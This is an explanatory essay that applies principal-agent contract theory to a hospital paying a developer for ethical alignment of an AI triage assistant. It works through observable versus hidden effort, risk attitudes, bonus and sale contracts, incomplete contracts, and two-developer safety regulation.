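# Paying for ethical AI alignment when the developer's effort can and cannot be observed

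## The model: a user pays a developer for alignment effort

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully check. Economists use the idea to study how owners pay managers and how insurers write policies, and it also applies to buying an AI system that should meet certain ethical objectives, such as treating patients alike whatever their gender. Aligning the system with those objectives takes effort, and a developer who skimps may still deliver a system that looks fine. How much the buyer should offer to pay, and for what, depends mainly on how much of the developer's work the buyer can see and prove, and on which of the two can better bear risk.

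### A hospital buys a triage assistant

A hospital wants software to help its nurses with triage, the sorting of arriving emergency patients by urgency. Hospitals normally buy AI from outside. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 and that 88% of those had tools from third-party developers, though about half also had some of their own making. In this model, the hospital is the user and principal, and the developer is the agent.

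*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) illustrates what the developer's ethical effort might consist of. Young and Matthews turned about 9,300 real visits to a Boston emergency department into short case descriptions, and paired nearly all of them with a copy that had the patient's gender and first name swapped. Five language models then rated the cases on the five-level urgency scale that most US emergency departments use. Depending on the model, the swap changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. For Google's Gemini-3-Flash, removing name, age and gender cut the rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, which is about how often the model changes its answer when it gets the same case twice. Agreement with the human triage scores fell by only 2.3%.

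So the repair itself can take little effort, but finding out which repair a given model needs takes work. Asking the models to reason step by step, an obvious fix to try, lowered agreement with the human scores for all five and made the ratings more sensitive to gender for four. With another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, putting the patient's age back into the description partly restored a tendency to rate women as less urgent. A developer who runs tests like these and acts on the results has made a high effort, while one who ships the model unchanged has made a low effort. A buyer may well see no difference between the two products in a sales demonstration.

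The hospital can observe results for itself. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, June 2026) measured such results at three US emergency departments before and after they adopted an AI triage tool. Revenue rose by $15.4 million and visits by 9.6%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, of which the tool accounted for 15.6 after adjustment for other changes. Danaher, whose subsidiary sells the tool, paid for the study, and two of the authors are entitled to royalties, so the size of these gains calls for some caution. The figures still show the kind of benefit a hospital can measure, and that such benefits also depend on things other than the tool. How to value them is open to dispute too, since the highest price at which a 5% gain in efficiency would pay for itself was $66.02 per visit under the hospital's own cost accounting and $4.69 under a flat cost per visit.

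### Where the model comes from

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024), a discussion paper from the University of Pisa, models this relationship formally. The following month, Yoo and Giannetti presented the same model in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* at XAI.it, an Italian workshop on explainable AI. They adapt it from *Microeconomic Theory*, the 1995 graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, which calls the problem hidden action.

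*Moral Hazard*, a set of Wharton School lecture slides by Goldstein, presents the textbook model, in which the principal owns a firm, the agent manages it, and π stands for profit. The adaptation is almost entirely a change of names. The owner becomes the user, the manager becomes the developer, and profit becomes the benefits of an ethically aligned system. The mathematics is unchanged, so most of what economists have worked out about it since the 1970s carries over. The model's fit is less certain, because profit goes to the owner, whereas much of the benefit of fair triage goes to patients, who are not party to the contract.

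Yoo and Giannetti's own example of high effort is Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written set of ethical principles to shape how a language model behaves. They assume that stricter alignment costs the developer more, but do not try to measure how much more. This seems reasonable for the triage assistant, where most of the cost is testing, but the cost will vary greatly between products.

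### Who moves when, and what a contract can depend on

Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives the standard order of events. The principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts chooses how much effort to make, chance affects the outcome, the result appears, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. Stole also assumes that the principal keeps to the contract and does not renegotiate it partway through. The take-it-or-leave-it offer gives the principal, here the user, all the bargaining power, which is a strong assumption when the user is a hospital facing one dominant supplier.

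A contract can depend only on things that are observable, meaning the user can see them, and verifiable, meaning the user can also prove them to a court or an arbiter. For example, the hospital's engineers might notice that the developer never ran a gender-swap test but have no document that would persuade a judge. Yoo and Giannetti use only the word "observable", but their contract on the alignment level also needs that level to be verifiable. The benefits are verifiable in their model, so pay can always depend on them.

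### Effort, benefits and chance

The developer chooses an alignment effort e, which is either high (e1) or low (e2). The user then receives benefits π, which range from a lowest to a highest possible value. The density f(π|e) describes how likely each value is, given the effort. Yoo and Giannetti assume that f(π|e) is above zero for every value of π under both efforts. Any result can therefore follow either choice, so no result proves that the developer chose low effort. Stole points out that if some results could occur only under low effort, the user might be able to do as well as if effort were observable.

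High effort also has to be worth something to the user. The condition for this is first-order stochastic dominance. Write F(π|e) for the probability that benefits come out at π or below. High effort dominates low effort if

F(π|e1) ≤ F(π|e2) for every π, with strict inequality on some interval.

Put the other way round, whatever benefit threshold the hospital cares about, high effort makes it at least as likely that benefits will pass it. Expected benefits are then higher as well, because the gap between the two averages equals the area between the two curves:

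E[π|e1] − E[π|e2] = ∫ [F(π|e2) − F(π|e1)] dπ > 0.

This is condition (2) in both of Yoo and Giannetti's papers, and the model needs it. Just before it, they mistakenly state a condition (1), that f(π|e1) ≥ f(π|e2). Every density integrates to one, so if one density were at least as large as the other everywhere, their difference would be nonnegative and integrate to zero, and the two densities would have to be equal. Effort would then have no effect, and the strict part of condition (2) would fail. Goldstein's slides state dominance only in terms of the distribution functions. Neither of Yoo and Giannetti's proofs uses condition (1), so deleting it fixes the model without affecting either proof.

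An example with three possible results shows the difference. Stole uses it for a related purpose. The first two rows are his probabilities, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Poor result | Middling result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability under low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of this result or better, high effort | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
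| Chance of this result or better, low effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio (low effort ÷ high effort) | 1.25 | 4 | 0.2 |

High effort dominates low effort, since each number in the third row is at least as large as the corresponding number in the fourth. High effort still makes two of the three results less likely, because the good result can become more likely only if at least one other result becomes less likely.

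The last row gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under low effort divided by its probability under high effort. A ratio above one is evidence of low effort. Here the middling result is much stronger evidence of low effort than the poor one, even though the user prefers the middling result. Dominance therefore does not guarantee that better results are better evidence of high effort, and Goldstein gives the same warning about the textbook model. This matters once pay has to depend on what can be inferred about effort from the results.

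### What each side wants

Yoo and Giannetti describe the developer by a utility function,

U(w, e) = v(w) − g(e),

where w is the pay, v(w) is what the pay is worth to the developer, and g(e) is the burden of the effort. More pay is always better, and high effort is the heavier burden, so g(e1) > g(e2). Keeping the two terms separate means that effort weighs the same on a well-paid developer as on a badly paid one.

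The shape of v describes the developer's attitude to risk. If v(w) = w, only average pay matters and the developer is risk-neutral. If each extra unit of money is worth less to the developer than the one before, the developer is risk-averse. Suppose v(w) = √w and a coin toss decides whether the developer is paid 0 or 100. Average pay is 50, but average utility is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, the same as from a sure payment of 25. The other 25 is the risk premium, the extra expected pay that makes up for the uncertainty. If the toss is between 36 and 64, average pay is still 50, but average utility is (6 + 8)/2 = 7, the same as from a sure payment of 49, so the premium is only 1. Compensating a risk-averse developer for a small risk therefore costs much less than compensating them for a large one.

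The user is risk-neutral and wants the highest expected value of π − w. Goldstein justifies the textbook's version of this assumption by diversification. An owner with many investments is little affected by changes in the value of one, while a manager's income depends on a single firm. The same reasoning applies to a large hospital chain dealing with a start-up. It is much less convincing for a small clinic that buys from a big technology company, because the clinic is more exposed to risk than the company.

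The user cannot offer just anything. The developer has to be willing to sign, which is the participation constraint:

∫ v(w(π)) f(π|e) dπ − g(e) ≥ ū.

Here w(π) is the developer's pay under the contract when benefits are π, and ū is the reservation utility, what the developer would get by refusing the contract, for instance by working for another customer. Yoo and Giannetti's wording is a little confusing here, since they add that a developer who rejects the contract receives zero. If that were the value of refusing, ū would be zero. Expected pay above the minimum the developer would accept is called rent.

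If the contract cannot name the effort, the developer chooses it after signing, and high effort has to be the choice that suits the developer. This is the incentive constraint:

∫ v(w(π)) f(π|e1) dπ − g(e1) ≥ ∫ v(w(π)) f(π|e2) dπ − g(e2).

When effort is verifiable, only the participation constraint applies, and a fixed fee is enough. When effort is hidden, a fixed fee adds the same amount to both sides of the incentive constraint, so it gives the developer no reason to choose e1. Economists call the best outcome the first-best when effort is contractible and the second-best when it is hidden. Both constraints allow w(π) to be negative, in which case the developer would owe the user money after a bad result. Yoo and Giannetti do not impose limited liability, a floor on pay that would rule this out.

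### The running example

Yoo and Giannetti give no numbers, so the ones used from here on are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The triage assistant brings the hospital a benefit of either 300 or 100, which can be read as thousands of dollars.

| | High effort (e1) | Low effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that benefits are 300 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that benefits are 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
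| Expected benefits | 260 | 180 |
| Effort cost g(e), risk-neutral developer | 36 | 0 |
| Effort cost g(e), risk-averse developer | 2 | 0 |

The risk-neutral developer has v(w) = w and a reservation utility of 64. The risk-averse developer has v(w) = √w and a reservation utility of 8. Refusing the contract is therefore worth a sure 64 to both, since √64 = 8. Their effort costs, 36 and 2 respectively, are also equivalent from that starting point, because raising sure pay by 36, from 64 to 100, raises √w by 2, from 8 to 10. Any difference between the contracts the two developers need will therefore come from their attitudes to risk.

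High effort dominates low effort here because it doubles the chance of benefits of 300, and benefits are at least 100 either way. The likelihood ratio of low to high effort is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for benefits of 300 and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for benefits of 100. With only two possible results, the better one is always better evidence of high effort, so the complication in Stole's example does not come up.

The integrals also turn into weighted averages. Let wH be the pay when benefits are 300 and wL the pay when they are 100. A contract meant to bring about high effort then has to satisfy the participation constraint

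0.8 v(wH) + 0.2 v(wL) − g(e1) ≥ ū

and, if the effort is hidden, the incentive constraint as well:

0.8 v(wH) + 0.2 v(wL) − g(e1) ≥ 0.4 v(wH) + 0.6 v(wL) − g(e2).

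## When the contract can name the alignment level

If the hospital can see and prove how much alignment effort the developer made, the contract can require high effort and withhold part of the fee for anything less, so only the participation constraint applies. Yoo and Giannetti solve this case by finding the lowest pay the developer would accept for each level of effort, then comparing what the hospital would have left after paying it.

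### The cheapest pay for a given level

Once the effort e is fixed, expected benefits no longer depend on the pay. The user therefore wants to minimise expected pay,

∫ w(π) f(π|e) dπ,

subject to the participation constraint. At the solution the constraint holds with equality. If the developer expected more than ū, the user could shave a little off the pay after every result and the developer would still sign.

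Let γ be the multiplier on the constraint. Differentiating with respect to the pay at each value of π separately gives

−f(π|e) + γ v′(w(π)) f(π|e) = 0.

The first term is what it costs the user to raise pay slightly when benefits are π. The second is what that raise contributes towards getting the developer to sign. Both terms contain the same density, which is above zero everywhere, so it cancels:

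1/v′(w(π)) = γ for every π.

Here v′(w) is the utility the developer gets from one more unit of money, so 1/v′(w) is the money it takes to give the developer one more unit of utility. This amount has to be the same whatever the result. For a risk-averse developer, v′ falls as pay rises, so two different amounts of pay never have the same v′, and the pay has to be constant.

In the running example, v(w) = √w, so 1/v′(w) = 2√w. Suppose the hospital offers the risk-averse developer 110.25 if benefits are 300 and 64 if they are 100. Average utility from pay under high effort is 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 10, just enough to cover the effort and the reservation utility. At these pay levels, an extra unit of utility costs the hospital 21 after the good result and 16 after the bad one. The hospital can save money by paying less after the good result and more after the bad one, until pay is 100 and an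 extra unit of utility costs 20 in both cases. Expected pay falls from 101 to 100, and the developer is just as well off.

Stole gives a more general version, the Borch rule, which allows the user to be risk-averse too. It requires the ratio of the two sides' marginal utilities of money to be the same for every result. With a risk-neutral user, this reduces to the equation above, and the user in effect insures the developer. If the user is risk-averse and the developer risk-neutral, the developer in effect insures the user. Pay is then w(π) = π + k, where k is a negative constant, so the developer bears all the variation in the benefits and the user keeps −k whatever the result. A small clinic that buys from a big technology company is closer to this second case.

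With a risk-neutral user and a risk-averse developer, the fixed fee w* has to satisfy v(w*) − g(e) = ū, so

w* = v⁻¹(ū + g(e)).

The risk-averse developer's payment is (8 + 2)² = 100 for high effort and 8² = 64 for low effort. A fixed fee for the risk-neutral developer is the same, at 64 + 36 = 100 for high effort and 64 for low effort.

The risk-neutral developer would also accept many other schemes. For this developer v′ equals 1 at every level of pay, so the equation always holds with γ = 1 and only the average pay matters. The hospital could pay a flat 100, or 110 after the good result and 60 after the bad one, or even 90 after the good result and 140 after the bad one. All three average 100 under high effort. Paying more after the bad result would discourage effort if the developer could choose it, but here the contract requires high effort.

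### Which level the user buys

The second step compares the two levels, and the figures are the same for both types of developer.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 260 | 180 |
| Fixed fee | 100 | 64 |
| What the user nets | 160 | 116 |

The hospital buys high alignment. In general, the user does so only if the added benefit exceeds the added fee:

E[π|e1] − E[π|e2] > v⁻¹(ū + g(e1)) − v⁻¹(ū + g(e2)).

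In the example, high effort adds 80 to the hospital's benefit and 36 to the fee, so the hospital asks for it. If high effort cost the risk-neutral developer more than 80, the hospital would ask for low effort, even though it could observe and enforce either level. For the risk-averse developer, the switch comes at an effort cost of 4, where the fee for high effort would be (8 + 4)² = 144, which is 80 more than the fee for low effort. The hospital would also choose low effort if high effort raised the chance of the good result from 0.4 to anything below 0.58, since the added benefit would then be less than 36.

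Yoo and Giannetti's Proposition 1 combines the two steps. The optimal contract names the alignment level e* that is best for the user and pays a risk-averse developer the fixed fee v⁻¹(ū + g(e*)). For a risk-neutral developer, a fixed fee is one of many optimal schemes. They describe e* as the level that maximises the user's benefits, which must mean benefits after paying the developer, because average benefits before pay are always higher under high effort.

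The assumption that the user has all the bargaining power matters less here than one might expect. According to the University of Michigan's lecture notes, *Base (Symmetric Information) Model for Contract Theory*, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that neither side can do better without the other doing worse, and a change in the reservation utility changes how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose better alternatives raise the risk-averse developer's reservation utility from 8 to 10. The fees become 144 for high effort and 100 for low effort, and the hospital nets 116 and 80 respectively. The hospital still pays a fixed fee for high effort. However, the difference between the two fees grows from 36 to 44, because a better-paid developer values each extra unit of money less and needs more to make up for the same effort.

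### What a clause on alignment needs

The clause works only if effort is observable and verifiable and the two sides can define high alignment in words. The contract also needs a consequence for low effort. In the example, a fee of 64 or less after proven low effort is enough, because either developer values 64 with low effort exactly as much as 100 with high effort. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a similar contract is optimal even when monitoring is imperfect. It provides the agreed pay if the work is judged acceptable and a worse fixed payment otherwise.

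Constitutional AI is a useful example because it starts from a written document. Suppose the contract requires the developer to train the triage assistant on a constitution whose principles include that a patient's gender should not affect the urgency rating unless it is medically relevant. An arbiter could check much of this.

| Part of the work | What an arbiter can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
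|---|---|---|
| Writing the constitution | The text, its date, and whether it contains the agreed principles | Whether these principles are adequate for triage |
| Training the model on it | Training logs and saved versions of the model | Whether the training was thorough enough |
| Testing the result | Scores on an agreed set of gender-swapped cases, which someone else can reproduce | Whether those cases resemble the hospital's own patients |
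| Fixing what the tests turn up | The changes, and the scores after them | Whether a more diligent developer would have found more |

Standard paperwork can help with the middle column. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) lists model cards, which document a model, and datasheets, which document its training data, among the tools for external oversight of AI. A hospital could require both in the contract. But the developer writes them, and they mostly record that certain steps took place.

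The items in the right-hand column are harder to verify, and they cover much of what the hospital is paying for. Step-by-step reasoning backfired in Young and Matthews's tests, but in a log it would look like a conscientious attempt at a fix. An arbiter would have to rerun the gender-swap test to find out that the reasoning had made matters worse, and even a good test score is only noisy evidence of how hard the developer tried.

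### Effort the user can see but not prove

When the hospital's engineers can see the effort but not prove it, the user can often do better than paying as if effort were hidden, according to Hermalin and Katz (1991) in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*. This requires that the two sides can renegotiate after the user has seen the effort but before the benefits come in.

Suppose the hospital and the risk-averse developer sign a contract that pays 144 if benefits are 300 and 4 if they are 100. A court can enforce the contract because the benefits are verifiable. After the developer does the work, the hospital's engineers inspect it. If they see high effort, the contract is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 units of utility to the developer, the same as a sure 100. The hospital offers to replace the contract with a flat 100. The developer has no reason to refuse, and the hospital saves 16 compared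 with the expected payment of 116. If the engineers see low effort, the contract is worth only 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 units, and the hospital offers a flat 36.

The developer can work this out in advance. High effort leads to a utility of 10 − 2 = 8 and low effort to 6, so the developer chooses high effort and receives the fee of 100 from Proposition 1. No court has to rule on the effort. If the hospital pretended to have seen low effort and offered only 36, the developer could reject the offer and keep the original contract.

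The result depends on the user having some information about the developer's effort before they renegotiate. Hermalin and Katz contrast it with earlier work by Fudenberg and Tirole, who found that renegotiation lowers welfare when the user has no such information. The result also depends on how the two sides bargain. In the example, the hospital makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Hermalin and Katz's main results. They tried to extend those results to cases where both sides have some bargaining power, but the proof contained an error. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, give a correct proof under a slightly stronger assumption, which any constant split of the gains from renegotiating satisfies.

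Edlin and Hermalin also describe cases where the method can fail. If hard work leaves the developer too tired to bargain well, it may do better by saving its energy, and the first-best may be unattainable. If the benefits are weak evidence of effort, the original contract needs a very large gap between the pay for good and bad results. The developer might then owe money after a bad result, which a court could treat as an invalid penalty. Because of its timing, the method suits a hospital with its own technical staff and a proper acceptance period.

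### Why a contract on values leaves gaps

So far this section has assumed that a contract can describe high alignment. Hart and Moore (1988) observe in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties to a contract often cannot describe future circumstances in enough detail for a court to tell later which ones occurred. Ethical terms add to this difficulty. As Stanczak and colleagues note, a contract that stipulates "no harmful bias" is underspecified, because what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. Even the narrower principle about gender in triage has an exception for medical relevance, and somebody has to decide when that exception applies.

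Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, make the broadest version of this argument. They compare the reward function, the scoring rule that designers use to train an AI system, to a contract between a human principal and a human agent. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. They think human contracts are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", and that writing a community's norms and values into an AI system is just as impossible as writing a complete contract.

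Contracts are incomplete partly for practical reasons. People fail to foresee every circumstance, and drafting and enforcing detailed terms costs money. Some facts are unobservable, or impossible to prove at a reasonable cost. Other reasons are strategic. One side may know about a gap and keep quiet because closing it would make the contract less valuable to them. A triage developer who had privately discovered a problem like the effect of age on DeepSeek-V3.1 would have little reason to propose a clause about it.

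Human contracts work despite their gaps, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, because law and custom fill many of them. They borrow an example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that nobody mentioned. A human worker with the same written terms would walk around the vase, because the worker would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed after breaking it. The contract therefore has an implied term about vases. The right action also depends on the situation, and breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

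A software developer is subject to law and custom too, so implied terms can fill some of the gaps in a triage contract. They probably help most with failures that nearly everyone would condemn. They help less when doctors disagree about what fair treatment requires, because an arbiter then has no settled norm to apply. The contract can name an expert to settle such questions later, with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give this as one reason to leave a contract incomplete on purpose.

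None of this rules out the contract in Proposition 1, because its clause only has to separate high effort from low effort, which takes much less than a full statement of human values. A list of documents and tests can do that if the cheapest way to satisfy the list is to exert high effort. Suppose instead that the risk-neutral developer can satisfy every item at a cost of 10, without doing the work that costs 36. The developer then collects the fee of 100 and keeps an extra 26, and the hospital gets less than it paid for.

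### A floor on only one of two developers

Even if alignment is perfectly verifiable, a further difficulty can arise when a product has two developers. A triage assistant, for example, may be built by one company that trains a general-purpose language model and another that adapts it for hospitals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) call the first company the generalist and the second the specialist, and analyse what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist only.

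In their simplest example, the generalist brings the system to a safety level β0 at a cost of β0². The specialist then raises it to β1 at a cost of (β1 − β0)². The two companies share revenue equal to the product's final safety level, β1. With equal shares and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its existing safety level of 0.50. The generalist knows that the specialist will raise the product to 0.49 from any starting level, provided it doesn't make a loss. If the shares stay equal, the generalist does best by investing nothing. Its profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist pays for all the safety and has 0.0049 left. Laufer and colleagues instead let the two companies agree on new shares that maximise their joint profit. The generalist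 then takes about 88% of the revenue, invests 0.245 and earns about 0.37, and the specialist earns nothing. In both cases, final safety falls to 0.49.

That drop is tiny, but the effect can be larger. With equal shares, the same formulas imply that the generalist stops investing for any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50, so a floor of 0.38 would lower final safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, some weak floor lowers final safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level of 0.50 cannot do this.

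The model is about regulation. A single hospital's contract would hardly change how much a large AI company invests in safety, but a standard clause that most hospitals adopted might, particularly if it required slightly less than vendors already deliver. As a remedy, Laufer and colleagues propose floors for both companies. In the same example, a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist raises final safety to 1 and each company's profit to 0.25. Both gain because each earns revenue from the other's investment, and without the floors neither could rely on the other to invest that much.

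## Hidden effort and a developer indifferent to risk

Now suppose the hospital cannot tell how much alignment effort the developer made. It sees only the benefits, 300 or 100, so pay can depend only on them. If the developer is risk-neutral, hidden effort need not cost the hospital anything on average, but the hospital can no longer use a flat fee.

### Why a flat fee fails

When effort was observable, the hospital could buy high effort for a flat 100. If it offers the same fee now that effort is hidden, the developer keeps 100 − 36 = 64 after high effort and the full 100 after low effort. The developer therefore chooses low effort, expected benefits fall to 180, and the hospital nets 80 instead of 160. Raising the flat fee doesn't help, because the developer still keeps 36 more with low effort. At a fee of 200, for example, it keeps 200 with low effort and 164 with high effort. *Moral Hazard: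 Base Models and Two Extensions* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016), a survey of the theory, states the general result that an agent on a fixed wage picks whichever effort costs the least.

A hospital that foresees this would offer a flat fee of 64, which is just enough for a developer who makes a low effort, and would net 116. A flat fee is the right contract for low effort, whether or not the hospital can observe effort. The hospital stands to gain the other 44 from a better contract.

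Pay that varies with the benefits can also make things worse. One of the schemes that worked for observable effort paid 90 after the good result and 140 after the bad one. With hidden effort, the developer would expect 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 140 = 120 from low effort and only 64 from high effort, so it would choose low effort and the hospital would net 60. To encourage high effort, pay has to be higher after the result that high effort makes more likely.

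### The smallest bonus that works

How much higher follows from the incentive constraint. For the risk-neutral developer it is

0.8wH + 0.2wL − 36 ≥ 0.4wH + 0.6wL.

Collecting the terms gives 0.4(wH − wL) ≥ 36, so

wH − wL ≥ 36/0.4 = 90.

High effort costs the developer 36 more and raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.4, so the bonus has to be at least 90 for the effort to pay. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, derive the same rule for any case with two efforts and two results. If p1 and p2 are the chances of the better result under high and low effort, then

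minimum bonus = [g(e1) − g(e2)] / (p1 − p2).

The two chances affect the minimum bonus only through their difference. If a triage assistant nearly always does well whatever the developer does, the bonus must be large, because effort rarely changes the result. If high effort raised the chance of the good result by only 0.2, the minimum bonus would be 180.

The incentive constraint fixes the gap between the two payments, and the participation constraint fixes their level. Expected pay under high effort has to be 64 + 36 = 100. With a gap of 90, this means paying 118 after the good result and 28 after the bad one:

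0.8 × 118 + 0.2 × 28 = 100.

The hospital nets 260 − 100 = 160, the same as when it could observe the effort. In Laffont and Martimort's version, the payment after the bad result is negative because they set the value of refusing the contract at zero. Here refusing is worth 64 to the developer, which raises both payments by 64 and keeps them above zero.

At a gap of exactly 90, the developer expects 64 from either level of effort and is indifferent. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. A real hospital would prefer a margin, which it can get at no extra cost by paying 120 or 20. Average pay under high effort is still 100, but the developer now expects only 60 from low effort.

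### Selling the benefits to the developer

Yoo and Giannetti take a different route. Their Proposition 2 holds that, with a risk-neutral developer, an optimal contract for hidden effort leads to the same alignment level and the same expected utilities as when effort is observable. They prove it with the contract

w(π) = π − α,

where α is a fixed amount that they call the alignment price. The developer in effect buys the whole stream of benefits from the user for α.

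The proof starts from what the user could get if effort were observable. The user would pay an average of ū + g(e) and choose the effort that maximises

E[π|e] − g(e) − ū.

Call that effort e*. Under the sale contract, the developer chooses e to maximise

E[π|e] − α − g(e).

The two expressions differ only in α and ū, which do not depend on e, so the same effort maximises both. The developer chooses e* because it now receives all the extra benefit of effort and bears all the extra cost.

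The price comes from the participation constraint. The developer signs if E[π|e*] − α − g(e*) ≥ ū, so the highest price it will accept is

α* = E[π|e*] − g(e*) − ū.

The user receives α* whatever the benefits turn out to be, and α* equals what the user would net on average if effort were observable.

No other contract can do better, though Yoo and Giannetti leave this step of the argument implicit. Any contract that works when effort is hidden is also available when effort is observable, since the user can name the same effort and offer the same pay. Hidden effort therefore cannot raise what the user gets, so a contract that gives the user as much as the best contract under observable effort must be optimal.

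In the example, α* = 260 − 36 − 64 = 160. The developer receives 300 − 160 = 140 after the good result. After the bad one its pay is 100 − 160 = −60, which means that it owes the hospital 60. From high effort it expects

0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × (−60) − 36 = 64,

and from low effort

0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × (−60) = 20.

It chooses high effort, and the hospital nets 160.

The proof works for any number of effort levels and possible results, and it does not require better results to be stronger evidence of high effort. In Stole's three-result example, the middling result was stronger evidence of low effort than the poor one. The sale contract would still pay more after the middling result, and the developer would still choose the right effort level, because it cares only about average benefits minus the cost of effort.

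### Other contracts that do as well

Selling all the benefits is sufficient to reach the first-best but not necessary, since the payments of 118 and 28 also reach it. Laffont and Martimort likewise treat the sale as one of several contracts that do so. In the example, any bonus of at least 90 works, as long as average pay under high effort stays at 100.

| Contract | Pay after 300 | Pay after 100 | Developer expects, high effort | Developer expects, low effort | Hospital nets |
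|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 100 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 80 |
| Bonus of 90 | 118 | 28 | 64 | 64 | 160 |
| Bonus of 125 | 125 | 0 | 64 | 50 | 160 |
| Sale (bonus of 200) | 140 | −60 | 64 | 20 | 160 |

The developer's pay never falls below zero if the bonus is 125 or less. With a larger bonus, the developer owes the hospital money after a bad result, and a small start-up may be unable to pay it.

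The sale amounts to a bonus of 200, the full difference between good and bad benefits. This bonus is large enough to induce high effort whenever high effort is worth buying. High effort is worth buying if the added chance of a good outcome, times 200, exceeds the cost of the effort. Dividing both sides by the added chance shows that the minimum bonus, which equals the cost divided by the added chance, is then below 200.

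The advantage of the sale is that the hospital needs to know very little to get the right effort. To set the minimum bonus, it must know both the cost of effort and the change in probability. Suppose high effort actually costs the developer 50. A bonus of 90 then adds only 0.4 × 90 = 36 to expected pay, so the developer chooses low effort. Under the sale, high effort adds 80, so the developer still chooses it, provided that it has signed. If the cost were 90, the developer would choose low effort under the sale, which would be the right choice for the two sides together. The hospital still needs to know the cost to set the price, because at a cost of 50 the developer would refuse to pay more than 146.

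### What "the same" means

Effort and average payoffs are the same as in the observable case, but a different party bears the risk. The next table shows each side's payoff after each result, with the developer's effort cost of 36 deducted.

| Contract | Hospital, good result | Hospital, bad result | Developer, good result | Developer, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 100, effort verified | 200 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
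| Bonus of 90 | 182 | 72 | 82 | −8 |
| Sale for 160 | 160 | 160 | 104 | −96 |

The hospital averages 160 in every row and the developer 64. With the flat fee, the hospital bears all the risk. After the sale, the developer bears it all, and one time in five a developer who did everything right loses 96. A risk-neutral developer does not mind, because its average is the same. Yoo and Giannetti introduce hidden effort by writing that it leads to a welfare loss. Proposition 2 is the exception, and it holds only if the developer is indifferent to risk.

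They also suggest that such incentives lead to "a more transparent and accountable AI system". "Accountable" may be fair, since the developer pays for bad results. But the hospital learns nothing about what the developer did. It can be confident of high effort only because it has calculated that high effort is more profitable for the developer. If it has the developer's costs wrong, it won't be able to discover the mistake from the contract.

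Nor does "first-best" mean best by some ethical standard, since harm to patients counts only so far as the hospital's benefits reflect it.

### Who measures the benefits

Proposition 2 requires a reliable measure of π. *Lecture Slides* (Holmstrom, 2016), for a course at MIT, sets out the usual assumption that both sides see the result. In a triage contract, however, most of the data would come from the hospital, which has a reason to understate its benefits. Under the sale, a hospital that reports 100 when the benefits were 300 collects 60 instead of paying 140, a gain of 200. With the minimum bonus it would gain 90. The hospital's gain from misreporting always equals the bonus, so an independent measure is most needed when the developer's incentives are strongest.

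Economists have studied the same difficulty in farming, where the tenant is the one with a reason to under-report. In *Optimal share contracts with moral hazard on effort and in output reporting*, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2007) analyse tenants who choose their own effort and also report the output that they share with the landlord. The optimal contract in their model is second-best and tolerates some shirking and under-reporting. In the hospital's case, the developer is tempted to shirk and the hospital is tempted to under-report. A developer who expects false reports will refuse the contract or ask for a higher base payment.

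Accidental errors do much less damage. Suppose the hospital's records mistakenly show a quarter of good results as bad, and both sides know this. The chance of a recorded good result is then 0.6 under high effort and 0.3 under low effort. The minimum bonus rises to 36/0.3 = 120, and the hospital can pay 148 for a recorded good result and 28 for a recorded bad one. Average pay under high effort is 0.6 × 148 + 0.4 × 28 = 100, as before. A risk-neutral developer doesn't need extra pay to accept random variation in its pay, so a rough measure that neither side can manipulate may be better than a precise one that the hospital controls.

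### When the user's conduct matters too

The model assumes that nothing the user does affects π, which is the assumption least likely to hold for an AI system. Yoo and Giannetti themselves write that users share responsibility for ethical AI and should follow the design specifications, monitor the system's outputs and correct biased decisions.

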